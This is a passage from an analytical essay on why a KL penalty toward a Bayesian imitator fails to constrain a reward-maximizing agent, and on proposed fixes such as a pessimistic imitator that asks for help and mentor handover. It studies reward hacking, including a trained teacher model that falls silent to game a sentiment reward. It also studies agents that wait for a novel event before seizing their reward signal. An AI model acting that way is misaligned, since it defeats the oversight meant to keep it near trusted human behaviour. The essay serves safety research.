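however long the sequence. If an accurate description of the nurse starts with a weight of 1/1,000, the imitator's total error over her whole career is at most 6.9 nats. Few other methods of prediction offer such a strong guarantee. However, the inequality holds for false hypotheses too. An agent that acts as a false hypothesis predicts also accumulates at most log(1/w) nats, where w is the weight of that hypothesis when the agent starts.

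The theorem uses *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that produce probabilities for the next symbol in a sequence. A program of ℓ bits has a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. No computer can carry out the procedure exactly.

The *description length* of something, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces or recognizes it. A string of a million zeros has a short description, while a record of a million random coin flips almost certainly doesn't. Switching programming languages changes all description lengths by at most a constant. If the Bayesian model gives a hypothesis weight 2^−D, an agent can follow that hypothesis while diverging from the model by at most D bits, or about 0.69D nats.

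### A hypothesis that past records can't rule out

Let E be an event that has never happened, where an event is any condition on the history that a program can check. One example in the paper is that the next action will probably send an email to the White House. Take any hypothesis about the person, and write a second program that behaves exactly like the first until E happens and from then on pursues the agent's reward as well as it can. The second program needs some extra code:

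- a test for whether E has happened, of length K(E);
- a definition of the reward, of length K(U);
- a number that determines when the search for a good plan can stop;
- a fixed amount of code, d, to carry out the search and join the parts together.

Call the total extra length D. The second program's starting weight is then at least 2^−D times the first's. Until E happens, the two give identical probabilities to everything the person does, so no record of the person can change the ratio between their weights. Every hypothesis has a partner of this kind, and the weights of all the hypotheses add up to one, so together the partners hold at least 2^−D of the total. When E happens, they all switch to the same reward-seeking plan, π\*. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of later actions at least 2^−D times the probability that π\* gives it, and

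$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\xi)\;\le\;D\log 2\;\approx\;0.69\,D\ \text{nats}$$

The preprint divides by log 2 instead of multiplying by it. With natural logarithms, that gives a bound of 1.44D nats, about twice what the proof supports, so the theorem is true as printed but looser than necessary. Cohen and colleagues kept the abstract's claims unchanged when they published the paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025.

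The proof doesn't depend on the person's character, because the records of good and bad people alike are compatible with a later switch. It constructs a plan whose reward is arbitrarily close to the maximum, and an agent that makes the best use of a budget of 0.69D nats must do at least as well.

A small example shows why the agent incurs the divergence only once. Suppose a ward's nurses have always used one brand of insulin pump, and a new brand arrives. Under the ordinary hypotheses, a nurse withholds each dose with probability 0.1, as before. Under a switching hypothesis with a weight of 1/1,024, or 2^−10, she withholds every dose once the new pump is in use. The agent withholds every dose from then on (these are direct calculations):

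| Dose after the new pump arrives | Imitator's probability of withholding | Divergence, nats | Total, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 10.9% | 2.22 | 4.51 |
| 3 | 18.0% | 1.71 | 6.23 |
| 4 | 54.5% | 0.61 | 6.83 |
| 5 | 91.6% | 0.09 | 6.92 |
| 6 | 99.1% | 0.01 | 6.93 |

The total never exceeds 10 bits, or 6.93 nats, even if the agent withholds insulin for years. With a fixed reference that withholds 10% of doses, the same behaviour added about 1,105 nats a day. The totals differ because the imitator updates its weights on the whole history and treats the agent's actions as the nurse's. After four withheld doses in a row, it gives the most weight to the switching hypothesis.

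Designers could freeze the imitator's weights when the human records end, so that every withheld dose adds 2.29 nats to the penalty. But a frozen imitator would also penalize good behaviour in new situations. Suppose there are ten sensible ways to adapt to the new pump, and a nurse would pick one and keep to it. If the frozen imitator gives each way a probability of 10% at every dose, an agent that does what the nurse would do accumulates a penalty of 2.3 nats per dose. Continued updating would reduce this penalty by letting the imitator learn which way was chosen, but it would also let the agent pass off its own plan as a change in the nurse's behaviour.

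### Why more data helps so slowly

An agent doesn't have to cause the new event. It can copy the reference exactly, which uses none of its budget, and start optimizing when the event comes. A longer record of human behaviour leaves fewer things that have never happened, which makes this strategy harder but doesn't necessarily prevent it. Cohen and colleagues ask readers to compare the simplest unprecedented event of the past month of their lives with the simplest one in their second month of life. The recent event is harder to describe, so K(E) is larger and the switch uses more of the budget.

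But they prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the amount of data, the logarithm of that logarithm, and so on. The proof needs only events of the form "the history has reached length T". Each happens exactly once, and describing it takes about as many bits as describing the number T. Some enormous numbers, such as 10 to the power of 10 billion, have very short descriptions, so there is always a simply described moment ahead.

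That moment may be far beyond the life of any agent. A more practical case is an agent that will wait only until the record has doubled in length. That stretch always contains a power of two, and describing 2^n requires only describing n. The coding formula that Ebtekar and Cohen use, log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂(n + 1), gives 8.6 bits for the first power of two after a million steps and 10.2 bits for the first one after a trillion, apart from a constant. Having a million times as much data therefore increases this description length by only about 1.1 nats.

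The bound also depends on the data through the threshold at which the search stops. This threshold is the target value multiplied by the probability that the mixture assigned to the whole history, which shrinks with every step. Any number slightly below the best achievable one will do, so the program mainly has to specify its order of magnitude. For a history with a probability of 2^−1,000,000,000, the same coding formula gives about 40 bits, and a history a billion times longer would add about 32 more. Cohen and colleagues describe the result as independent of the amount of training data, which either overlooks this term or assumes that regularities in the history keep it small. With the plan used in their proof, the safe budget could grow roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, which is still far too slow for designers to rely on.

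### What the argument assumes

The theorem is sound mathematics about an ideal predictor. It becomes a warning about KL penalties only if several further things are true.

*The imitator stays uncertain in new situations.* A careful Bayesian imitator must stay uncertain because the records contain no evidence about what the person does after E. Trained networks sometimes become confident instead. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studies learned reference policies whose predictive variance, the spread of the actions they predict, collapses. In one test, the researchers fixed the reference's average actions at a level that achieved 60% of optimal performance and set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance shrank, the KL terms grew very large and training became unstable.

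For two normal distributions with the same variance, the KL divergence is the squared difference between their means divided by twice the variance. Shifting the mean action by 0.5 therefore gives a divergence of 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. If an imitator were overconfident and predicted too small a variance, the KL penalty would strongly discourage an agent from switching plans. This protection is accidental, because the penalty would be just as large for a change of behaviour that a new situation calls for.

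*The agent can find and amplify unlikely behaviour.* For an ideal optimizer, this follows from the definition of KL divergence. An agent that learns by trial and error starts near the reference, so if D is 30 bits, it would at first sample the complete plan only about once in a billion attempts. It may still learn the plan if partial versions already earn more reward, because training can then make those versions gradually more likely.

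*Reward-seeking plans are simple.* In the theorem, a program's simplicity depends on its length, not its running time. "Search all plans and choose the best" is a short program, but no existing computer could finish running it. An imitator that must make each prediction in a fraction of a second can't include it among its hypotheses, and writing out a detailed plan step by step instead would take many bits. This assumption therefore seems the weakest one for present systems. It probably becomes more realistic as imitators improve, because people plan, and a good model of them needs some machinery for planning. A switching hypothesis could then reuse that machinery with a different goal, which would take much less extra code.

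*Near-maximal reward is dangerous.* For this claim, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier results. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that when resources are limited, optimizing only some of the features people care about can be arbitrarily bad for the rest. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that making high long-term reward nearly certain requires extensive control over anything that might interfere, including people. The paper's own scenario is an agent in the real world that could seize control of its reward signal and set it to the maximum forever. If nothing safe earns nearly as much, and the agent is clever enough to see this, any budget that permits near-maximal reward also permits disaster. For an agent that plays chess in a simulator, near-maximal reward may just mean excellent chess, and the theorem would be no cause for alarm.

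### Real models and realistic budgets

Cohen and colleagues say the main limitation of their negative result is that language models are not Solomonoff inductors. But they argue that Solomonoff induction formalizes extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone whose models are becoming more careful and open-minded. Ebtekar and Cohen also raise the possibility, suggested by recent work they cite, that neural networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction.

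The argument requires the imitator to reserve some probability for a person who changes abruptly after a particular event. A general preference for simple explanations isn't enough. The theorem doesn't apply to an imitator that fits three constants in a standard formula for insulin doses, because it has no such hypotheses. But that imitator would predict people badly whenever they really do change, so designers who want better imitation will tend to move towards models that allow abrupt changes. The exact weighting by program length matters less. Any Bayesian imitator is vulnerable if each of its hypotheses has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until a particular event and different ones afterwards, and the counterpart's weight isn't too small.

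The size of the weight depends on D, for which the theorem gives no number. Cohen and colleagues call the constant d small, and compare it to the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But even 100 bytes of code is 800 bits, or 555 nats. A budget of 20 nats covers only 29 bits, less than four bytes. At budgets of that size, the proof doesn't guarantee the agent a near-optimal plan, unless the programming language happens to make one exceptionally short. The proof doesn't show that the budget is safe either, because it gives only an upper limit on how much of the budget switching uses.

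Developers rarely set a lifetime budget. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes an early method that raises the penalty coefficient β when the divergence is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below. The open-source training code open-instruct uses a fixed β of 0.05. If a reply can earn a reward between 0 and 1 and the penalty covers the reply's total divergence, then using more than 20 nats is never worthwhile at this β, because the penalty would exceed the largest possible gain of 1. The history also resets with each conversation, so an agent can't incur the divergence once and benefit in every later conversation.

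A long-lived agent would face very different incentives at the same penalty coefficient, β = 0.05. If it earned an extra 0.1 per step for a million steps after switching, the total gain of 100,000 would outweigh the penalty for a divergence of up to 2 million nats, far more than any plausible D requires. The objection about budget size is therefore strong for chatbots that write single replies but weak for agents that keep one continuous history for months. A strict lifetime budget would help the long-lived agent's designers, but they would have to keep it small even as the agent's useful departures from human behaviour add up.

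### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the agent's reference policy. A separate model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. Positive replies are a reasonable sign of good teaching in ordinary conversations, but few people would want a teacher to maximize them.

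The researchers did seven training runs, three with a budget of 20 nats per episode and four with 10. They raised the budget gradually from zero over the first half of training. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others. That is reasonable in a study of what strong optimization does, but an estimate of how often a budget of 10 nats fails would need to include all four.

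The trained teachers mostly stayed silent. A silent teacher tends to get a silent student, and the sentiment model rated an empty reply as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Empty turns use very few tokens, so many more fit into an episode. For illustration, an episode of normal exchanges that each take 40 tokens and score 0.9 would earn about 5.8, while an episode of silent exchanges that each take eight tokens and score 0.5 would earn 16.

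The agent used most of its KL budget in the first few responses. After that, silence was the obvious continuation of the transcript and added very little divergence, much as in the example with the new pump. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent could also switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more empty turns and again added divergence essentially only once. A budget of 10 nats was too small for this, and the agent kept the conversation silent only some of the time.

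GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts from the agents and from the untrained reference:

| Comparison | First judged "better" | First judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against reference | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against reference | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The 95% margins of error are between 2.2 and 5.1 percentage points, so the decline is clear even with a fairly crude judge. In every comparison, the agent with the larger budget usually lost on both criteria.

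The researchers also lengthened the episodes to 512 tokens and retrained the agents with the same total budget, so the average divergence per token had to fall by half. Even so, the teacher's share of empty responses stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because a longer episode leaves more time after the switch. This result supports their advice to monitor the total divergence.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agents had moved further from real people than from the model of them. With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference does only once in about 22,000 conversations. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." This is a judgement, because nobody counted such conversations. Internet text contains many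 damaged transcripts and blank lines, and Mixtral imitates these as well as real teachers, so the silence might be more common in the data than in a classroom.

The experiment supports part of the argument. The reference gave enough probability to a simple and inhuman behaviour for the agent to build on it, and the total KL divergence was small because most of it came at the start. However, the experiment doesn't test whether reward-seeking plans are simple. Silence has a short description whether or not it earns reward. In the theorem, a plan is simple because "maximize this reward" is a short instruction, however intricate the resulting behaviour. The experiment gives no evidence that 20 nats would have been enough if the best strategy had required elaborate manipulation of the student.

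The conversations also contained no unprecedented event for the agent to wait for. They began with an ordinary exchange, and the agent made the situation unfamiliar by falling silent. The result shows that an agent can lead an imitator into a strange pattern, but it doesn't show that the agent would behave well for a long time and then exploit a change in the world.

### Whether a penalty on unfamiliar states would close the gap

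The trouble starts with new events, but the theorem implies that a penalty on unfamiliar states would not prevent it if the penalty is the KL divergence between the occupancy measures of the agent and the same Bayesian imitator. Discarding information can't increase KL divergence, so a plan that stays within 0.69D nats over whole trajectories also stays within 0.69D nats when only the visited states are compared. The imitator's mixture already includes a person who seeks reward after the event, and hence the states such a person would reach. Because the fault is in the reference, Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator.

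A limit on chi-squared divergence would be much stricter than one on KL divergence. Suppose that D is 20 and that none of the imitator's other hypotheses lead to the same actions. Following the plan with certainty then has a KL divergence of 13.9 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about a million. But as with quantilization, such a strict limit also restricts good actions that people rarely take.

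Designers fit a density penalty directly to recorded states, so it doesn't depend on the imitator and could discourage the agent from causing new events. The pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* is also very likely to avoid causing new events up to a chosen level of complexity, including bad ones that nobody has defined. But new events also come from other people, the weather and the passage of time. An agent that only has to wait for one gains its opportunity without causing anything unfamiliar.

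After such an event, the effect of a density penalty depends on how it treats the rest of the state. Suppose the model of familiar states evaluates the type of insulin pump and the patient's glucose separately, and the new pump adds 8 nats to the penalty in every state while a dangerous glucose level adds 6. Safe treatment now has a penalty of 8 and dangerous treatment a penalty of 14, so the agent has the same reason to avoid harm as before. If the penalty is instead capped at 8, both treatments have a penalty of 8, and the agent loses that reason. In either case, the agent can lower its penalty by getting the old pump back, as the storeroom robot does by restoring the old shelves.

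The clock event in the proof is easier to deal with. A density model that leaves out the date doesn't change when the clock reaches a particular number, so it would keep penalizing dangerous glucose levels even if the imitator had become uncertain about the nurse. Designers can extend this protection by leaving out every feature whose novelty is harmless, but they have to decide in advance which features those are. A well-chosen state penalty could therefore narrow the gap considerably, but not close it.

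Ebtekar and Cohen respond to novelty by giving control to a trusted mentor. They measure how novel a moment is by its *stopping complexity*, the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly there. A moment just after a simple new event has low stopping complexity, whoever caused the event. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its Bayesian model also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. No past record can rule out that a new event will bring −L from then on. The same reasoning that the reward-seeking agent could exploit makes this agent pessimistic. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, the mentor takes over.

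If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), for a constant C, the optimizing part of the agent never triggers E before a mentor has. The protection also covers events that arise without the agent, because the mentor is in control immediately after them. But each additional ten bits of event complexity requires L to be 1,024 times as large, and the theorem's limit on how often the mentor must step in for safety grows in proportion to L. The exact agent is also incomputable.

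The rule doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad. Stopping complexity can't be much higher than the description length of the time step, so the mentor may have to take over merely because the step count has reached a number with a short description. The agent also can't be the first to achieve a superhuman result if the result has a short enough description and no mentor can achieve it. Bolder mentors would relax this restriction, but the guarantee against disasters holds only if none of them ever causes one.

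## An imitator that asks for help when it is unsure

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but replacing the Bayesian imitator, whose uncertainty in new situations allows actions the trusted person would never take. A suitable replacement is the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It underestimates the probability of every action and uses the probability left over to ask the person what to do. Earlier theory of imitation covered only environments that restart, such as one where a driving agent gets a new car after every crash. The pessimistic imitator keeps learning from the person in an environment that never restarts.

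### How the imitator chooses

The imitator starts from the same weighted hypotheses about the person as a Bayesian one. It also has a setting α between 0 and 1, and makes each decision in four steps:

1. Rank the hypotheses by their current weight.
2. Keep a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it.
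4. With the remaining probability, ask the person to choose the action.

Suppose three hypotheses have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The second has a third of the combined weight of the top two, so it stays. The third has only a tenth of the total, so it goes. The two that remain disagree about actions B and C:

| Action | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Pessimistic imitator | Bayesian average |
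|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | at least 0.75 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | at least 0.06 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | at least 0.09 |
| Ask for help | – | – | 0.3 | – |

The imitator takes action A 70% of the time and asks for help the other 30%. It never takes C on its own, because the first hypothesis may be right, in which case the person would never do C. A Bayesian imitator would give C a probability of at least 9%, and an agent could exploit that probability.

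If the second hypothesis is true, the person picks C in 30% of the requests for help, so C still happens 9% of the time. That is less than the 30% when she acts alone, because the imitator favours actions on which the hypotheses agree. But if the true hypothesis is in the set and the imitator asks with probability θ, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as when the person acts alone, which is 1.3 times here.

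The person's answers also settle the disagreement between the hypotheses. If she picks C, the imitator rules out the first hypothesis, which gave C no probability, and if she picks B, it rules out the second. The imitator learns only from actions she chose, not its own.

The earlier hypothesis that a nurse withholds every dose once a new insulin pump arrives has a weight of 1/1,024. The ordinary hypothesis says that she withholds 10% of doses. With α set to 1/10,000, the imitator keeps both. For the first dose with the new pump, it has a 10% chance of withholding and a 90% chance of asking for help. Once the nurse gives one dose with the new pump, the switching hypothesis is ruled out. As long as the true hypothesis stays in the set, a false one can cause extra requests for help but can't make the imitator more likely than the person to choose a dangerous action.

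### Why the limit is at least as strict as one toward the person

Let μ be the true hypothesis, which describes the trusted policy exactly, and let ν_α be the pessimistic imitator. If μ is in the set, the lowest probability in the set can't exceed the one that μ gives, so ν_α(a|h) ≤ μ(a|h) for every action a and history h. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so for any agent π,

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|h)}{\nu_\alpha(a|h)}\;\ge\;\log\frac{\pi(a|h)}{\mu(a|h)}$$

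Averaging both sides over what the agent does gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\nu_\alpha)\;\ge\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\mu)$$

By the chain rule, the inequality also holds for whole trajectories. Any agent within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person. An ordinary Bayesian imitator doesn't give this guarantee. An agent with a finite limit on its KL divergence from the imitator also never takes an action that the person would never take.

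Suppose the first hypothesis in the example is true. The pessimistic imitator protects against an agent that always takes C, because that agent's divergence from the imitator is infinite, while its divergence from the Bayesian average is at most 2.4 nats. The drawback is that an agent that always takes B also has an infinite divergence from the pessimistic imitator, even though the person takes B a tenth of the time and the agent's divergence from her is only 2.3 nats.

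The imitator's action probabilities add up to less than one, so an agent that must always act incurs a penalty even when it copies the imitator. If the imitator has a 30% chance of asking for help, the smallest possible divergence is log(1/0.7), or about 0.36 nats. If the hypotheses agree on nothing, every action has probability zero and every policy has infinite divergence. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, ideally with a person available to choose instead. Designers can give unfinished sequences a value of zero, so the agent acts whenever its budget allows.

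Uncertainty therefore increases the penalty for acting, whereas with a Bayesian imitator it reduces the penalty for departures. An agent that plans ahead might then prefer situations in which the hypotheses agree and try to keep its surroundings familiar, much as the storeroom robot does. This follows from the definition, but no experiment has tested it.

### How likely the truth is to stay in the set

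Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if the true hypothesis starts with weight w, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, this probability is at least 99%.

When the person chooses an action, one divided by the truth's weight does not rise on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a one-in-N chance of ever reaching N times its starting value. Here it starts at 100 and would have to exceed 10,000 before the truth could leave the set, so the chance of that ever happening is at most 1 in 100.

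The argument works only if the imitator updates its weights on actions that the person chose. The later paper by Cohen and colleagues defines the weights over the whole history, which would include the agent's own actions, although it states the theorem for data drawn from the person. Applying that definition literally would bring back the problem of an agent passing off its plan as a change in the nurse's behaviour. After the agent had withheld eight doses with the new pump, at a total of 18.4 nats, the ordinary hypothesis would have a weight of about one in 100,000. It would drop out of the set, and withholding would cost nothing from then on. Under the original rule, every withheld dose keeps adding at least 2.3 nats. (These are direct calculations.)

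### How often the imitator asks

If θ_t is the probability of a request at step t and there are |A| possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\right]\;\le\;\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Because the sum of cubes is finite, requests must become rarer, but they need not stop. If θ_t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask for help about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would keep asking forever.

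The size of the bound is a bigger problem. With three actions, w at 0.01 and α at 0.0001, the bound is about 7 × 10^15. Guaranteeing that requests make up less than 10% of all decisions would take about 7 × 10^18 steps. An insulin controller that makes 480 decisions a day would need about 40 trillion years to take that many steps.

The imitator did far better in a small simulation. An employee of a travel agency chooses restaurants for three demanding clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the place should have a Michelin star. She answers by intuition, with fixed probabilities that suit each client. The imitator considers about half a million hypotheses about those probabilities, and a client quits on seeing strong evidence that the answers come from the wrong probabilities. With α at 10^−14, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over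 20 runs, and no client quit. Some client needed a recommendation in about three eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked for help in roughly 4% of those.

If the hypotheses start with equal weights, the theorem's bound for this simulation is about 2 × 10^50. The proof is clearly very loose, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they don't know whether a better one exists. But the simulation was an easy test, because the true description of the employee was on the list.

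Readers of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the imitator, worried that some of its requests for help were unavoidable. If there are N equally weighted hypotheses, and each false one differs from the true one only once, at a different time from the others, the imitator has to ask about N times to eliminate them. The reply was that real data would at first eliminate a large share of the false hypotheses at every step, so the number of requests would grow only with the logarithm of N. After that, the number would depend on how much weight the remaining hostile hypotheses had compared with the true one.

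The objector was still worried, because if descriptions of a person are a trillion bits long, the true one could easily be 100 bits longer than the shortest hostile one, leaving room for around 2^100 hostile hypotheses ahead of it. Another reader sketched a rule that asks less often, for people who behave deterministically and choose between two actions, but the number of requests it makes also grows with the ratio of hostile weight to true weight. Nobody in the discussion had a way to estimate that ratio.

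The theorem for Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is better in this respect. Its limit on handovers for safety grows with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the starting weight of the true world model. The pessimistic imitator's limit grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/w once α is set below the true model's weight.

### Whether real people and models meet the conditions

The guarantee requires the truth to be among the hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this is often infeasible, since a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. They suggest that a hypothesis close to the truth may be enough, which seems plausible but is unproved. Neural networks also seldom give any action a probability of exactly zero. If five models of the nurse give withholding a dose a probability between 0.1% and 1%, the lowest is 0.1%, and an agent can withhold the dose with a KL divergence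 of 6.9 nats. Taking the minimum increases the divergence but does not rule out withholding the dose.

Designers also have to set α well below the truth's starting weight, which they don't know. If α is too large, the imitator may discard the truth. In the three-hypothesis example, if the discarded hypothesis is true and the person never takes A, the imitator still takes A 70% of the time. A smaller α is safer but leads to more requests, and the set can then contain up to 1/α hypotheses. Designers can make the choice easier by having the person make all the decisions at first, which usually raises the truth's weight. This doesn't help against hypotheses that agree with the truth throughout that period.

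Asking for help works only if someone is available to answer and it is safe to wait. A nurse can't answer a request every three minutes through the night, and a car at speed can't pause while its owner thinks. If many systems used similar imitators, one surprising event could make all of them ask for help at the same time. The theorems about how events unfold also assume that neither the person nor the world responds differently depending on who chose an action. A nurse who pays less attention because the device usually works well would violate that assumption.

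Responding to the request is fairly easy, because the person only has to choose the next action and doesn't have to judge whether the agent's plan is safe. But she may take over halfway through a plan she would never have started, when a safe next action may be hard to find. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the same concern about their mentors, who have to continue from whatever situation other policies have left them in.

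Finally, the person must never do the harmful thing. The limit is as strict as a limit on divergence from her actual behaviour, mistakes included. If a tired nurse occasionally withholds a dose by accident, an agent with a large enough budget may be able to withhold one for certain, even with a perfect imitator. The protection is therefore strongest against deliberate, elaborate acts that an ordinary nurse has no chance of carrying out by mistake, such as seizing control of a hospital's computers.

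### Attempts at a workable version

If the hypotheses include only programs that run in linear time, the imitator becomes computable, but it still has to track far too many programs. Cohen and colleagues call it intractable and give no experimental results for an agent held close to it.

The obvious substitute is an ensemble of several separately trained models that triggers a request for help when they disagree. By 2019, researchers had tried this for ordinary imitation in simulations that restart, and found that it made imitators more robust. Cohen and colleagues think it may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. Networks trained on the same records may all confidently make the same wrong prediction, in which case the minimum of their predictions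 is also wrong.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related method that works with existing models. The method picks one of k models at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to that output, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R rejections, it abstains. If s and R are both 1 and the models are the two hypotheses above, the method outputs A 70% of the time and abstains 30% of the time, as the pessimistic imitator does.

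More rounds reduce the abstentions and weaken the guarantee. With three rounds, the same example gives A 97.3% of the time, more than either model would. C remains impossible, because one model gives it no probability. In general, with s at 1, no output becomes more than R times as likely as under the most sceptical model, so a KL limit toward this sampler could be looser than one toward the person by up to log R nats per decision. (This follows directly from the algorithm.)

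Long outputs make agreement much rarer. If the lowest probability for each token were typically 90% of the average, the ratio for a 200-token reply would be about one in 1.4 billion, and the method would almost always abstain. A variant in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) sometimes returns one of the rejected outputs instead of abstaining. In the earlier example, with one round, it would output C 7.5% of the time even though one model gives it zero probability. That may suit a service that has to answer, but it removes the property that makes the pessimistic imitator useful as a reference.

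Neither sampling method picks its models by their weight given a person's behaviour or was designed as the reference for an agent that maximizes reward. The April 2026 proposal by Ebtekar and Cohen includes no experiments, so it doesn't fill this gap either. They cite 2025 work that trained neural networks to be pessimistic in a different context, which suggests that the idea might work.

### What staying close to human behaviour gives up

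People can often recognise a good result that they couldn't have produced. A weak chess player can see that a program has won, and a doctor can confirm that a new drug cures malaria without knowing how to discover one. If reaching such a result takes steps that nobody would have taken, a limit that keeps the agent close to human behaviour rules out useful steps along with dangerous ones. Better data about the person don't help, because the limit is meant to rule out steps the person wouldn't take.

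The loss depends on how rare the useful actions are. A budget of 10 nats a day lets an agent perform every day about as well as the person does on her best day in 60 years, as measured by the proxy. That would be extraordinary in most jobs. But if a beginner at chess would find the best move only once in 30 tries, an agent imitating her would need about 136 nats to play 40 best moves in a row. A budget that large gives almost no protection in a job where something can go badly wrong.

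The pessimistic imitator lowers performance further, because one plausible hypothesis can rule out an action that the person sometimes takes. Asking her for help also can't supply an idea that she doesn't have. Cohen and colleagues aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and concede that they have no route to the best possible performance.

One reply to the objection is that judging results has limits too. A doctor can see that the patients have recovered, but may not see what the agent did to the laboratory's budget, records or staff. If her approval is the reward and she can't see everything that matters, her approval is a proxy like any other. The objection is therefore convincing for a chess program or a formally checked proof, where the result contains nearly everything people care about and the methods can do little harm. When an agent acts in the world for months,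 a person who sees only the result misses much more of what matters, so it seems reasonable to give up some unfamiliar methods.

A middle course may be to have the agent judge plans by their worst plausible outcome instead of by their resemblance to human behaviour. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes such an agent and argues informally that it should modestly outperform a human mentor. The agent could take an unfamiliar step whenever it was confident enough about where the step would lead. The paper proves only that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor.

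If human-level work is enough, designers could run the imitator without a reward-seeking agent. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of people would threaten human survival. If they are right, a Bayesian imitator's unlikely behaviour matters mainly when something else, such as a reward-seeking agent, searches for it, and an imitator running alone may not need to be pessimistic.
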